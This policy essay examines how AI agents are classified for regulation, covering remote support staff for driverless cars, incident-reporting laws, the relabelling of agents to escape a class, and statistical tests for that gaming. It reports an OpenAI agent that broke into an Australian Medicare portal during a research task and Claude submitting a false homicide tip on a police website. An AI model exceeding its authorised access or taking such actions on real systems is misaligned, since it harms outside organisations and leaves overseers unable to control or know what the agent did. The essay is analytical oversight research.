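| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Correctness and handling time |
| Zoox | United States | Supervisors who watch performance in real time |

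The companies also give their remote staff different jobs. Most said that these staff cannot drive the vehicle. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said it had never used it outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The workers answer requests from a shared queue rather than each watching 43 cars. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of on-duty staff time per ride. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

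None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help or how often the answer changes what they do. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that this information is essential for judging how autonomous the cars are. Waymo considers the number of requests a poor measure because its cars usually resolve the problem before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but it doesn't apply to counting only the answers that changed a car's path, a figure Waymo also withheld as confidential business information.

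Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had told the senator's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a person outside the car can contribute to an error while the car's automation level stays the same. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that driverless cars are less safe than human drivers.

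Senator Edward J. Markey plans legislation that would set standards for remote workers' location and qualifications and for reporting, according to his office. AI agents in offices may rely on similar hidden staff, but this is an inference from self-driving taxis. A company could sell an "autonomous" refund agent that sends difficult cases to a contractor abroad, and a shop that saw only the finished refunds would not know about the contractor.

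### The work of classifying

Somebody also has to fill in the forms that put things into classes. Nurses have complained about this work since at least 1917. Bowker and colleagues cite an observation from that year that at every convention a nurse asks whether she should neglect her patients to write about them. Accreditation rules later required written care plans, but nurses wrote few.

When hospitals put NIC on computers, the design team suspected that nurses were sometimes choosing an entry already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. Nurses at a test site, who had to learn the classification and a new computer system together, compared it to visiting a different foreign country every day. The records from those months may therefore reflect the software's menus as much as the care nurses gave.

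An engineer who classifies an AI agent has the same incentive to pick the first plausible answer. The completed form would show her answers, but not that she had doubts or spent an afternoon on them.

Finer classes make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital has ten agents with ten tasks each, and classifying a task takes three hours. Assigning one class per agent might take 30 hours in total, while assigning one per task would take 300. If the hospital repeated the classification every time an agent gained a new tool, it could spend more time on the forms than on watching the agents. The NIC team faced a similar choice between detail and a list that busy nurses could use.

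### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the person whose name is in the log is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how someone can be held responsible for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

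Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but failed to close. Cooling water drained away, and backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

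The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know. They relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. So they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But other people had designed the control room, told workers to cut corners on valve tests, and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe. Those people had more control over the conditions than the operators, yet much of the news coverage focused on the operators.

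Elish applies the idea to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. When she wrote, the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that mostly drove itself and be ready to take over in an emergency.

A clerk who approves an agent's refunds is in a similar position. If the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had been real, the logs would have shown 910 people approving them. An investigator who read only one log might blame a careless individual, but the full set shows that most people in that job would have done the same.

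No one yet knows how often clerks will take the blame for agents. Elish uses a few well-known accidents to explain a pattern, and accidents with an obvious human culprit may attract more attention than those without one. A court could look beyond the log and hold the shop responsible for giving its clerk 400 requests a day. But the court would need evidence of that workload, and the class "a human approves each action" does not require the shop to keep any.

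### The cost to reviewers of keeping better records

Recording more about human oversight could help a clerk defend herself, but her employer could also use the records against her. In remote driving assistance, for example, May Mobility already records its workers' screens, reviews their individual performance, and dismisses those who keep making serious mistakes. Waymo measures how long its workers take and, after a mistake, immediately suspends their certification until they have had more training.

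These companies have good reasons to check the work, as the school bus incident shows, but workers respond to measures too. A clerk whose manager wants short handling times will read less. If her manager instead expects good reviewers to refuse 3 percent of requests, she can improve her statistics by refusing three refunds in every hundred without reading any of the requests, and three customers would be denied refunds arbitrarily.

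Keeping records also takes time away from review. If the clerk with 400 requests had to spend 30 seconds writing a reason for each decision, the writing would take three hours and 20 minutes of her shift. Her time to consider each refund would fall from 72 seconds to 42.

The NIC team compromised by naming nurses' interventions without prescribing every step. A shop could similarly record its clerks' total hours and requests without filming their screens. That would protect the clerks from some surveillance, but the records would omit the manager's instruction to clear the queue before lunch. Bowker and colleagues point out that people need records to prove that a classification has overlooked something, but the records contain only what the classification covers.

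## What reaches the regulator

Suppose a man sends the shop's refund agent a photograph of the same smashed lamp eleven times, under eleven names, and the agent pays him $480 each time. No clerk sees the requests, because each is below the $500 limit. A month later, the accounts department notices that the shop has lost $5,280. Several parties have to pass this information on before it reaches a public authority, and some of it is lost in the process.

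If the agent is in a light class, the shop has no duty to tell anyone about a loss of $5,280, and the authority learns nothing. Shops with agents in a heavy class do have a duty to report, but it usually covers only serious harm, and a loss of that size probably doesn't qualify.

If the incident qualifies for reporting, the shop fills in a form with the date, the name of the product and the type of harm, perhaps "financial loss". Unless the form has a space for it, the shop leaves out the $500 limit, even though that limit explains why no clerk noticed the refunds. An official adds the form to a database and may keep parts of it confidential, as NHTSA does with carmakers' descriptions of crashes. When a statistician counts the entries at the end of the year, the eleven refunds add one to the total, as would eleven thousand if the shop reported them together.

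An official who has only the total cannot tell what others left out. Each omission is sensible, because nobody could read the full log of every refund agent in the country.

### James Scott and legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argues that officials cannot govern a society in all its detail, so they reduce it to things they can count, map and compare. He calls the result legibility. Permanent surnames and land registers, for example, made it easier for governments to find people and tax them.

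One of Scott's examples is a French tax on doors and windows. Larger houses usually have more of both, so an assessor could estimate a house's size without going inside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible. The government could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but Scott writes that the damage to rural people's health lasted for more than a century. The tax records had no information about health, so an official who read only the records would have noticed nothing worse than a fall in revenue.

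Scott's German foresters show how a simplified record can also change what it describes. They first learned to estimate a forest's timber yield, ignoring nearly everything else that grew there. Then they planted forests to suit their tables, with one species in straight rows. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away plants and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

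Scott accepts that governments need legibility to help people as well as to control them. His worst cases involve powerful states and populations too weak to resist, which doesn't describe AI regulators and AI companies well. The officials he describes mostly made their own maps and counts, whereas a regulator of AI agents gets much of its information from the companies it regulates. His point about omissions still applies to AI regulators, who can also mistake a change in the record for a change in the world.

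### Halving the reports without changing the agents

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 agents, 200 have high authority, and 10 percent of those cause an incident each year. The other 800 have low authority, and 1 percent of them cause an incident each year. Together they cause 20 + 8 = 28 incidents a year. Only providers of high-authority agents must report incidents, so the regulator hears of 20.

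Providers now relabel half of the high-authority agents as low, without changing what the agents do. There are still 28 incidents, but only 10 of them involve the 100 agents left in the high class. The other 18 are in the low class, where the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent but nobody has to report. The regulator receives half as many reports as the year before, and the reported rate is still 10 percent, so the problem seems to have halved.

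The regulator would get exactly the same reports if the providers had made their agents safer or taken them off the market:

| What providers did with 100 high-authority agents | Reported incidents | Reported rate | True incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled them | 10 | 10% | 28 |
| Reduced their authority, so that their incident rate fell to 1 percent | 10 | 10% | 19 |
| Withdrew them from sale | 10 | 10% | 18 |

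The regulator could detect the withdrawal by counting the agents in the low class, because there would still be 800 instead of 900. To tell relabelling from a real reduction in authority, it would need information about incidents in the low class, which the rules don't require.

The reported rate stays at 10 percent only if the relabelled agents are as dangerous as the rest of their class. Providers would more likely relabel agents close to the boundary, which are probably less dangerous. Suppose the 100 relabelled agents have an incident rate of 5 percent and the other 100 a rate of 15 percent. Reported incidents then fall from 20 to 15, but the reported rate rises from 10 to 15 percent. The rate in the low class also rises, from 1 to about 1.4 percent, so both classes look more dangerous although no agent has changed.

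These results are all calculated, and nobody has observed them among AI agents. Few of the reporting requirements that could produce such figures are in force.

### The EU database

Under the EU AI Act, providers will have to enter their high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Only customers that are public authorities will have to register their use of a system. One entry could therefore cover an agent that runs in a single office or in ten thousand shops. The public will be able to read most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control.

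Many agents will never appear in the database because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system.

A provider that takes a system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) must register it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. The Council wanted to keep the duty, and the adopted amendment kept it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still require registration, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry.

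Under the 2024 text of the Act, such an entry gives the provider's name, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on for the exemption, and a short summary of its reasons. The provider does not have to say which tools the agent can use, how much money it can spend or how often people overrule it. Nor does it have to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, because that duty applies to high-risk systems. An official therefore could not look up whether an exempted agent had harmed anyone.

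These entries are still useful. If the providers in the invented market had relabelled their agents by claiming an exemption, 100 new exemptions would have appeared in the year that reports halved, giving an official a reason to investigate. But providers that rewrote an agent's intended purpose so that it no longer matched any use in Annex III would leave no entry.

The database can't yet show how often either happens, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

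### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, enters or alters a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
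- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

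New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it defines an incident in much the same way but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
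| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under both laws, a developer's duties depend on the size of its model, in some cases its revenue, and the severity of the harm, but not on how much authority an agent has. The company that sells the shop its refund agent probably built it on someone else's model, so it would have no duty to report even a very large fraud. A developer could not avoid these laws by relabelling an agent, but neither state will learn from the reports which levels of authority are dangerous.

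A Californian incident report must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form does not require the developer to state what the agent had permission to do or whether a person had approved the action. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong or whatever went wrong fell below the reporting threshold.

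A high threshold is reasonable for a small office that must react quickly to emergencies. But the number of critical safety incidents does not measure how often agents misbehave.

### What developers publish

A regulator that receives no reports can still read what companies say about their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) uses such public information to document 30 widely used agents and grades their autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five levels.

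The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those. Developers published much more about what their agents could do than about how they had tested them.

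Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The index covers only prominent products, and companies may have disclosed more since it was compiled. The index is still direct evidence about AI agents, and it suggests that a regulator could learn an agent's approximate level from public sources but usually not whether agents at that level are safe.

### The Medicare portal

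On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

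| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
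| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and Information Age reports that staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information.

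None of this suggests that the agent's class caused the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Kwon said it should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

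Categories may have slowed the response in the last few days, after the email arrived. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the prime minister's department, found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a company's agent that broke in during research. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

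The breach does not seem to fit any of the reporting duties above. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the published accounts don't describe the agent as deceiving OpenAI, so on a plain reading it was not a critical safety incident under California's law. New York's law and the EU's high-risk rules were not yet in force. Australia's general data-breach law covers personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach. OpenAI could have reported the breach to California anyway, but the public would not know, because such reports are confidential.

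No reporting deadline applied, though one might have helped. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did, and a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August. But both deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the first 54 days unless OpenAI knew earlier than the documents show.

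An authority class would probably not have given much warning either, because it records what a company allows its agent to do, and OpenAI had not given this agent permission to enter the portal. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, which sounds like work for a light class. A scheme that classifies only products on the market would not have covered the agent at all, because OpenAI was using it internally.

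Australia now plans to require such reports. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review does not itself create a duty to report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly.

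The new law will still need to define a reportable incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a threshold like California's would exclude the incident that prompted the law. A lower threshold would produce many more reports. By October, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

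### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay was almost the same as in Australia but seems to have arisen differently. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, and Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out.

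Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found Claude's tip in their site's records after Anthropic told them about it. The tip had been there since July, labeled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police, so no detective spent time on it. But the spam label also covers advertisements, pranks and broken submissions, so a count of spam would not have shown the police that an AI agent was using their form.

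Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after it told the police. The report sorts several incidents into four categories, one of which covers sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The category is accurate, but a reader could not tell from it alone whether a form was a request for a brochure or a tip about a murder.

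No reporting category examined here seems to have covered the tip. It injured nobody, and submitting a form on a website falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore appears to have told the police voluntarily.

Both incidents happened inside large AI companies, during training, testing or research. Two incidents are too few to show how long it usually takes authorities to find out, and the cases that companies disclose may differ from those they don't. But these two do show that an authority can learn of an agent's action months later, even when the action took place on a government website.

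### Finding the incident in the first place

A duty to report an incident helps only if somebody notices it, which can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

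The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the first pass having looked for the right signs and on a model reliably judging behaviour like its own.

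If California had asked Anthropic in July how many such incidents it had recorded, an honest answer would have been three. By September, it would have been four. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean a company has searched harder. In the invented market, a provider that never read its agents' logs would report no incidents and look safer than a provider that read all of its logs.

Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Few companies can search on that scale. The firm that sells the shop its refund agent could not afford to, and the shop caught the eleven lamps only because somebody in accounts was checking the month's refunds.

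## How a scheme can be designed to anticipate these effects

Bowker and Star end *Sorting Things Out* by advising people who design classifications to balance precision against useful ambiguity, keep the voices of those who classify and those they classify retrievable, and be sensitive to what the scheme excludes. Applying this advice to AI agents is another argument by analogy, but a regulator could turn each recommendation into a rule.

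An exact limit of $500 encourages providers to set their agents' limits at $499, while a vague limit lets them argue that their agents fall below it. The nursing researchers in Iowa fixed their labels and definitions but let hospitals adapt the activities listed under them. An agent scheme could likewise be exact about facts that trigger a duty and that an outsider can check, such as how much an agent can pay in a day, and let each shop decide how its clerks review refunds. Officials would gain little by prescribing every step of a review, because a clerk can follow the steps without reading the request.

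Bowker and Star worry that once a classification is built into software and people stop noticing it, the public has no part in changing it. To prevent this, a scheme could require anyone who sets a boundary or assigns a class to record their name, their reasons and any other class they considered. People affected could add objections to the same file. At the shop, the file might show that a manager chose a $500 limit because most refunds were smaller, and that a clerk later noted that fraudsters had worked out the limit. The next manager could then change the limit knowing why it was chosen. But an engineer who expects a court to read her doubts may leave them out, so the files would probably be less frank than the regulator hoped.

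Designers who are sensitive to exclusions ask who decides which agents count as "other". A scheme could require a stated reason for each agent placed in that class and require the regulator to publish how many agents it contains.

### Boundaries that are harder to exploit

A duty that rises gradually gives providers less reason to stop just below a threshold. Suppose the shop had to check a random sample of refunds after paying them, at a rate of 1 percent for every $100 in the agent's limit. With a $500 limit and 10,000 refunds a year, it would check 5 percent, or 500 refunds. Lowering the limit to $499 would save it one check a year.

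Some duties can't rise gradually. A shop either registers its agent or doesn't, and half a risk assessment is of little use. A gradual duty also gives every provider a small reason to understate its score, whereas a notch gives a reason only to providers near the boundary. To prevent understatement under a gradual duty, the regulator would have to measure scores accurately along the whole scale.

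Using several criteria makes it harder for builders to escape a class by changing one number, provided that good scores cannot cancel out a severe risk. Suppose assessors score agents from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and an average of 3 or more puts an agent in the strict class. An agent that scores 5 on one criterion because it can irreversibly empty a shop's bank account, but 1 on the other four, averages only 1.8 and avoids the strict class. It would be in the strict class if a single 5 were enough.

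That rule also compounds scoring errors. If assessors wrongly give a harmless agent a 5 on any criterion 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, 23 percent of harmless agents will get at least one 5 under a scheme with five criteria, and 46 percent will under one with twelve, as in ARC (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Builders would also work hard to turn each 5 into a 4, because the step between them would now be a notch on every criterion. The rule is therefore best limited to a few severe harms that an outsider can check.

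A shop gains no regulatory advantage by splitting an agent into three if the regulator assesses the three as one system, as the Commission's draft guidelines require in some cases. The shop should have to map the connections between its agents, because it may be the only party that knows them all. The rule also needs a limit, or two agents that share a calendar would count as one system. It could group agents only when their output can change the same payment. A shop might respond by having an employee paste one agent's recommendation into the next agent, so the regulator would have to trace the recommendation and treat an employee who merely copies it as part of the connection between the agents.

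None of this helps if a provider misreports the facts. In the earlier invented market, where the boundary was at 10, relabelling cost €20,000 for each point above it and the duties cost €90,000. Suppose auditors now check 3 percent of light-class agents at random and fine every provider they catch €1 million. That adds an expected €30,000 to the cost of relabelling:

| Preferred score | Reduce real authority | Relabel, with audits | Meet the duties | Cheapest option |
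|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €90,000 | Reduce |
| 12.5 | €62,500 | €80,000 | €90,000 | Reduce |
| 14 | €160,000 | €110,000 | €90,000 | Meet the duties |

The providers at scores of 12.5 and 14 would both have relabelled without the audits, which ensure that relabelling is not the cheapest option at any score. If auditors recognised only half of the relabelled agents they examined, they would have to audit 6 percent to get the same result.

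Auditors could catch more cases by concentrating on agents just below the boundary, but providers would soon report lower scores. A random sample avoids this and shows how common misclassification is. But if auditors checked 100 random agents and found nothing wrong, about 3 percent of the class could still be mislabelled. The evidence that enforcement works comes from lawsuits against American hospitals, not from random checks.

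### Testing for bunching

A regulator with enough data can test for bunching statistically. The usual method is the density test, which the economist Justin McCrary introduced in 2008. Researchers use it when they compare people on either side of a cutoff, such as students who narrowly won or narrowly missed a scholarship, because the comparison may be misleading if some of them could choose their side.

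*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that people may try to influence their scores, but if they cannot do so precisely, roughly as many will fall just above the cutoff as just below it by chance. McCrary's test estimates the density of cases on each side and tests whether the two estimates are equal at the cutoff. A simpler test counts the cases nearest the cutoff on each side.

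Suppose an official takes the 20 agents whose scores are closest to the boundary and finds 16 below it and four above. If each agent were equally likely to be on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2 percent of the time, so the official has reason to look further. A split at least as uneven as 12 to eight would occur about half the time, so finding 12 and eight would mean very little.

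*A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) applies both versions of the test to HIV patients, using a cutoff of 350 in their CD4 count, a laboratory measure of immune cells. Neither found significant bunching. Without bunching, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time in the simpler test and 19 percent in the other. Doctors have much less control over a patient's blood count than builders have over a spending limit.

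If a class depends on several scores, the boundary becomes a line or a surface, and bunching on one part of it can hide bunching on another. Suppose providers of finance agents understate their agents' authority, while providers of consumer agents exaggerate it to impress buyers. An official might find 16 of 20 finance agents on the side with lighter rules and 16 of 20 consumer agents on the side with stricter rules. If the official counted all 40 together, there would be 20 on each side, and the gaming would not show.

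Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026) propose a test for this problem in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*. They take the cases closest to the boundary, group them by the stretch of boundary they lie near, and check whether each group splits about evenly between the two sides. In two of the three real datasets they tried, the conclusions held over a wide range of choices about how many cases to include, but in the third the evidence of manipulation grew stronger as they included more. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) offers another density test for designs with several scores.

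Bugni and colleagues stress that a positive result shows a jump at the boundary but not what caused it. Builders below the line might have gamed the scheme by relabelling their agents, or they might have really reduced the agents' authority. The test can also miss gaming. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that it can fail when some people push cases up across a cutoff while others push cases down, and that it is a valid check only under extra conditions, such as manipulation in one direction.

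For this test, a scheme must record each agent's underlying score, because an official who knows only that an agent is "Level 3" cannot tell how close it is to Level 4. The scheme must collect scores from light-class agents too, or officials will have no scores to count on one side of the boundary.

Round numbers can also be mistaken for manipulation. The standard test assumes that scores vary continuously, but *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) says this is hard to assume in most applications. Many shops would choose a $500 limit even if no law mentioned it. If the light class included limits of exactly $500, those shops would seem to have chosen that limit to qualify. The regulator could set the boundary at an unusual amount, such as $470, or compare the limits with those from before the rule.

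Builders who know about the test can avoid it by stopping well short of the boundary, but this costs them more. In the invented market, a provider who prefers a score of 11 loses €10,000 by dropping to 10 and €40,000 by dropping to 9. A provider who prefers 12.5 would lose €122,500 by dropping to 9, which is more than the duties cost. If providers felt safe only at 9 or below, the range of preferred scores from which providers move down would shrink from three points to two.

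### Making leftover classes informative

Coders of deaths already separate causes that have no code of their own from causes that the doctor described too vaguely. A reason code would do the same for agents. Suppose a regulator had 1,000 agents in its minimal-risk class and required one of four reasons for each:

| Reason | Agents | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody examined it and found little risk | 700 | Check a sample |
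| It fits several classes | 140 | Classify its tasks separately |
| The provider lacks information | 100 | Ask the model's developer or the customer |
| No listed class fits | 60 | Consider a new class |

Readers would learn little from a published total of 1,000 agents, but the breakdown shows that 300 of them are in the class for some reason other than a finding of low risk. The law could require a review whenever the share of such agents passes 20 percent. Without that requirement, officials might watch the class grow for years, since nobody would have to act.

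A trigger based on size will miss a rare but severe case, so one serious incident in the class should also lead to a review. The size trigger should also cover classes with ordinary names, because a broad named class can serve as a leftover class, as in La Malfa and colleagues' test. Otherwise an official could avoid a review by moving agents that don't fit any named class well into the nearest one.

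Writing reason codes takes time. If the providers of 100,000 simple tools each spent five minutes on a form, the total would be more than 8,000 hours, mostly for tools like spam filters. The regulator could instead ask for reason codes only for tools that can act outside the provider's own software, such as by making payments.

Providers would also be tempted to tick "found little risk" every time, because the other answers invite questions. If they had to name the person who examined the agent and say when, a false answer would be riskier, and a random audit could start with that person.

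### Records that protect reviewers

A class that depends on human approval should come with evidence that the approval works. The shop could record how many hours its clerks spend on reviews, how many requests they get and how often they refuse. Refusals alone don't show whether the clerks are careful, so the shop could also plant false claims in the queue and count how many they catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands for a coding agent.

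The regulator would have to limit what employers can do with these records. Bowker and Star do not regard visibility as good in itself, and the nurses' experience shows why. Results for individuals are also imprecise. If a clerk catches 15 of 20 planted claims, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. If a team of ten catches 150 of 200, its rate is probably between 68 and 81 percent. The test can therefore help in assessing a team's workload and training, but it is a poor measure of one clerk's performance.

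A scheme could let managers and regulators see only team figures, and forbid employers from using them to decide pay or dismissals. It would need a minimum team size so that a manager could not see one person's figures by creating a team of one. Team figures would not help a clerk blamed for a wrong refund, so she should be able to see and copy her own records and add notes to them, such as "told to clear the queue before lunch". After a serious incident, an investigator could ask the clerk and her managers for individual records.

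These limits would make it harder for a shop to find a careless clerk. Managers might also plant claims that anybody would catch, or warn clerks when a test was coming. An outside auditor could supply the claims instead, at extra cost. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal poor review, but it did not test whether such limits protect reviewers.

### Revising the classes without losing the trend

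Bowker and Star compare classifications to buildings, which people keep altering long after the architect has left. A scheme for agents will need alterations too, and each one will make it harder to compare the years before and after. If a regulator redefined the strict class and reports rose the following year, agents might have become more dangerous, or the class might have become larger.

When a country adopts a new revision of the ICD, the international list of diseases, health statisticians separate these effects by coding one set of deaths under both the old and the new revision. This is called dual coding or bridge coding. Because the deaths are the same, any difference in the totals for each cause comes from the classification.

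Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did this for the United States, which changed revisions in 1999. The ninth revision had about 5,000 categories and the tenth about 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause had changed as well. They used 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80 percent of that year's total. For each cause i they calculated a comparability ratio:

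Cᵢ = deaths assigned to cause i under the new revision / deaths assigned to it under the old one

The new revision raised the recorded number of deaths from septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, by nearly 20 percent, from 17,791 to 21,258 (a ratio of 1.1949), although the deaths being classified were the same. This was partly because it moved deaths from septic shock out of the chapter for symptoms and ill-defined conditions and into septicemia. For viral hepatitis, the recorded number fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343.

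Statisticians can use the ratio to adjust older figures. The Wisconsin health department's guide *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of septicemia, which caused 317 deaths in 1998. Statisticians have to multiply that figure by 1.19, which gives about 377, before comparing it with the 1999 total. If Wisconsin had recorded 377 septicemia deaths in 1999, the apparent rise of 60 would have come entirely from the new coding.

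Anderson and colleagues note that a ratio of exactly 1 may mean that nothing moved or that equal numbers moved in and out. A ratio near 1 can also hide a change that involves many people. The ratio for heart disease was 0.9858, but the difference was 8,841 deaths.

Leaving hard-to-code records out of the sample can also bias the ratios. The American coding software rejected about a fifth of the records, and staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejects by hand before publication. Anderson and colleagues thought that leaving out the rest was unlikely to seriously bias the ratios. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*, however, says that the records omitted in Italy and Canada were probably the hardest to code and could have affected the ratios. Agents would pose the same problem, because the ones an assessor can't classify quickly are likely to be the ones that a revision affects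 most.

A regulator could not use another country's ratios either. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* found that these ratios vary between countries, probably because doctors report deaths differently and coders interpret the rules differently. It lists dual-coding studies in the United States, England and Wales, Scotland, Sweden, Italy, Spain, France and Canada, but reports that most European countries had not done one. Dual coding also works for smaller changes. *COVID-19 as cause of death* describes a Dutch study that processed the same death certificates by two methods after new COVID-19 codes and instructions arrived.

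An AI regulator could classify last year's 1,000 agents under both the old and the new scheme. Suppose the strict class grows from 200 agents to 300, a ratio of 1.5. The regulator would also have to reclassify last year's incidents rather than multiply them by 1.5, because the 100 extra agents may be less dangerous than the original 200. If the strict class had 20 incidents under the old scheme and would have had 26 under the new one, the ratio for incidents is 1.3, and 26 reports in the new scheme's first year would mean that nothing had changed.

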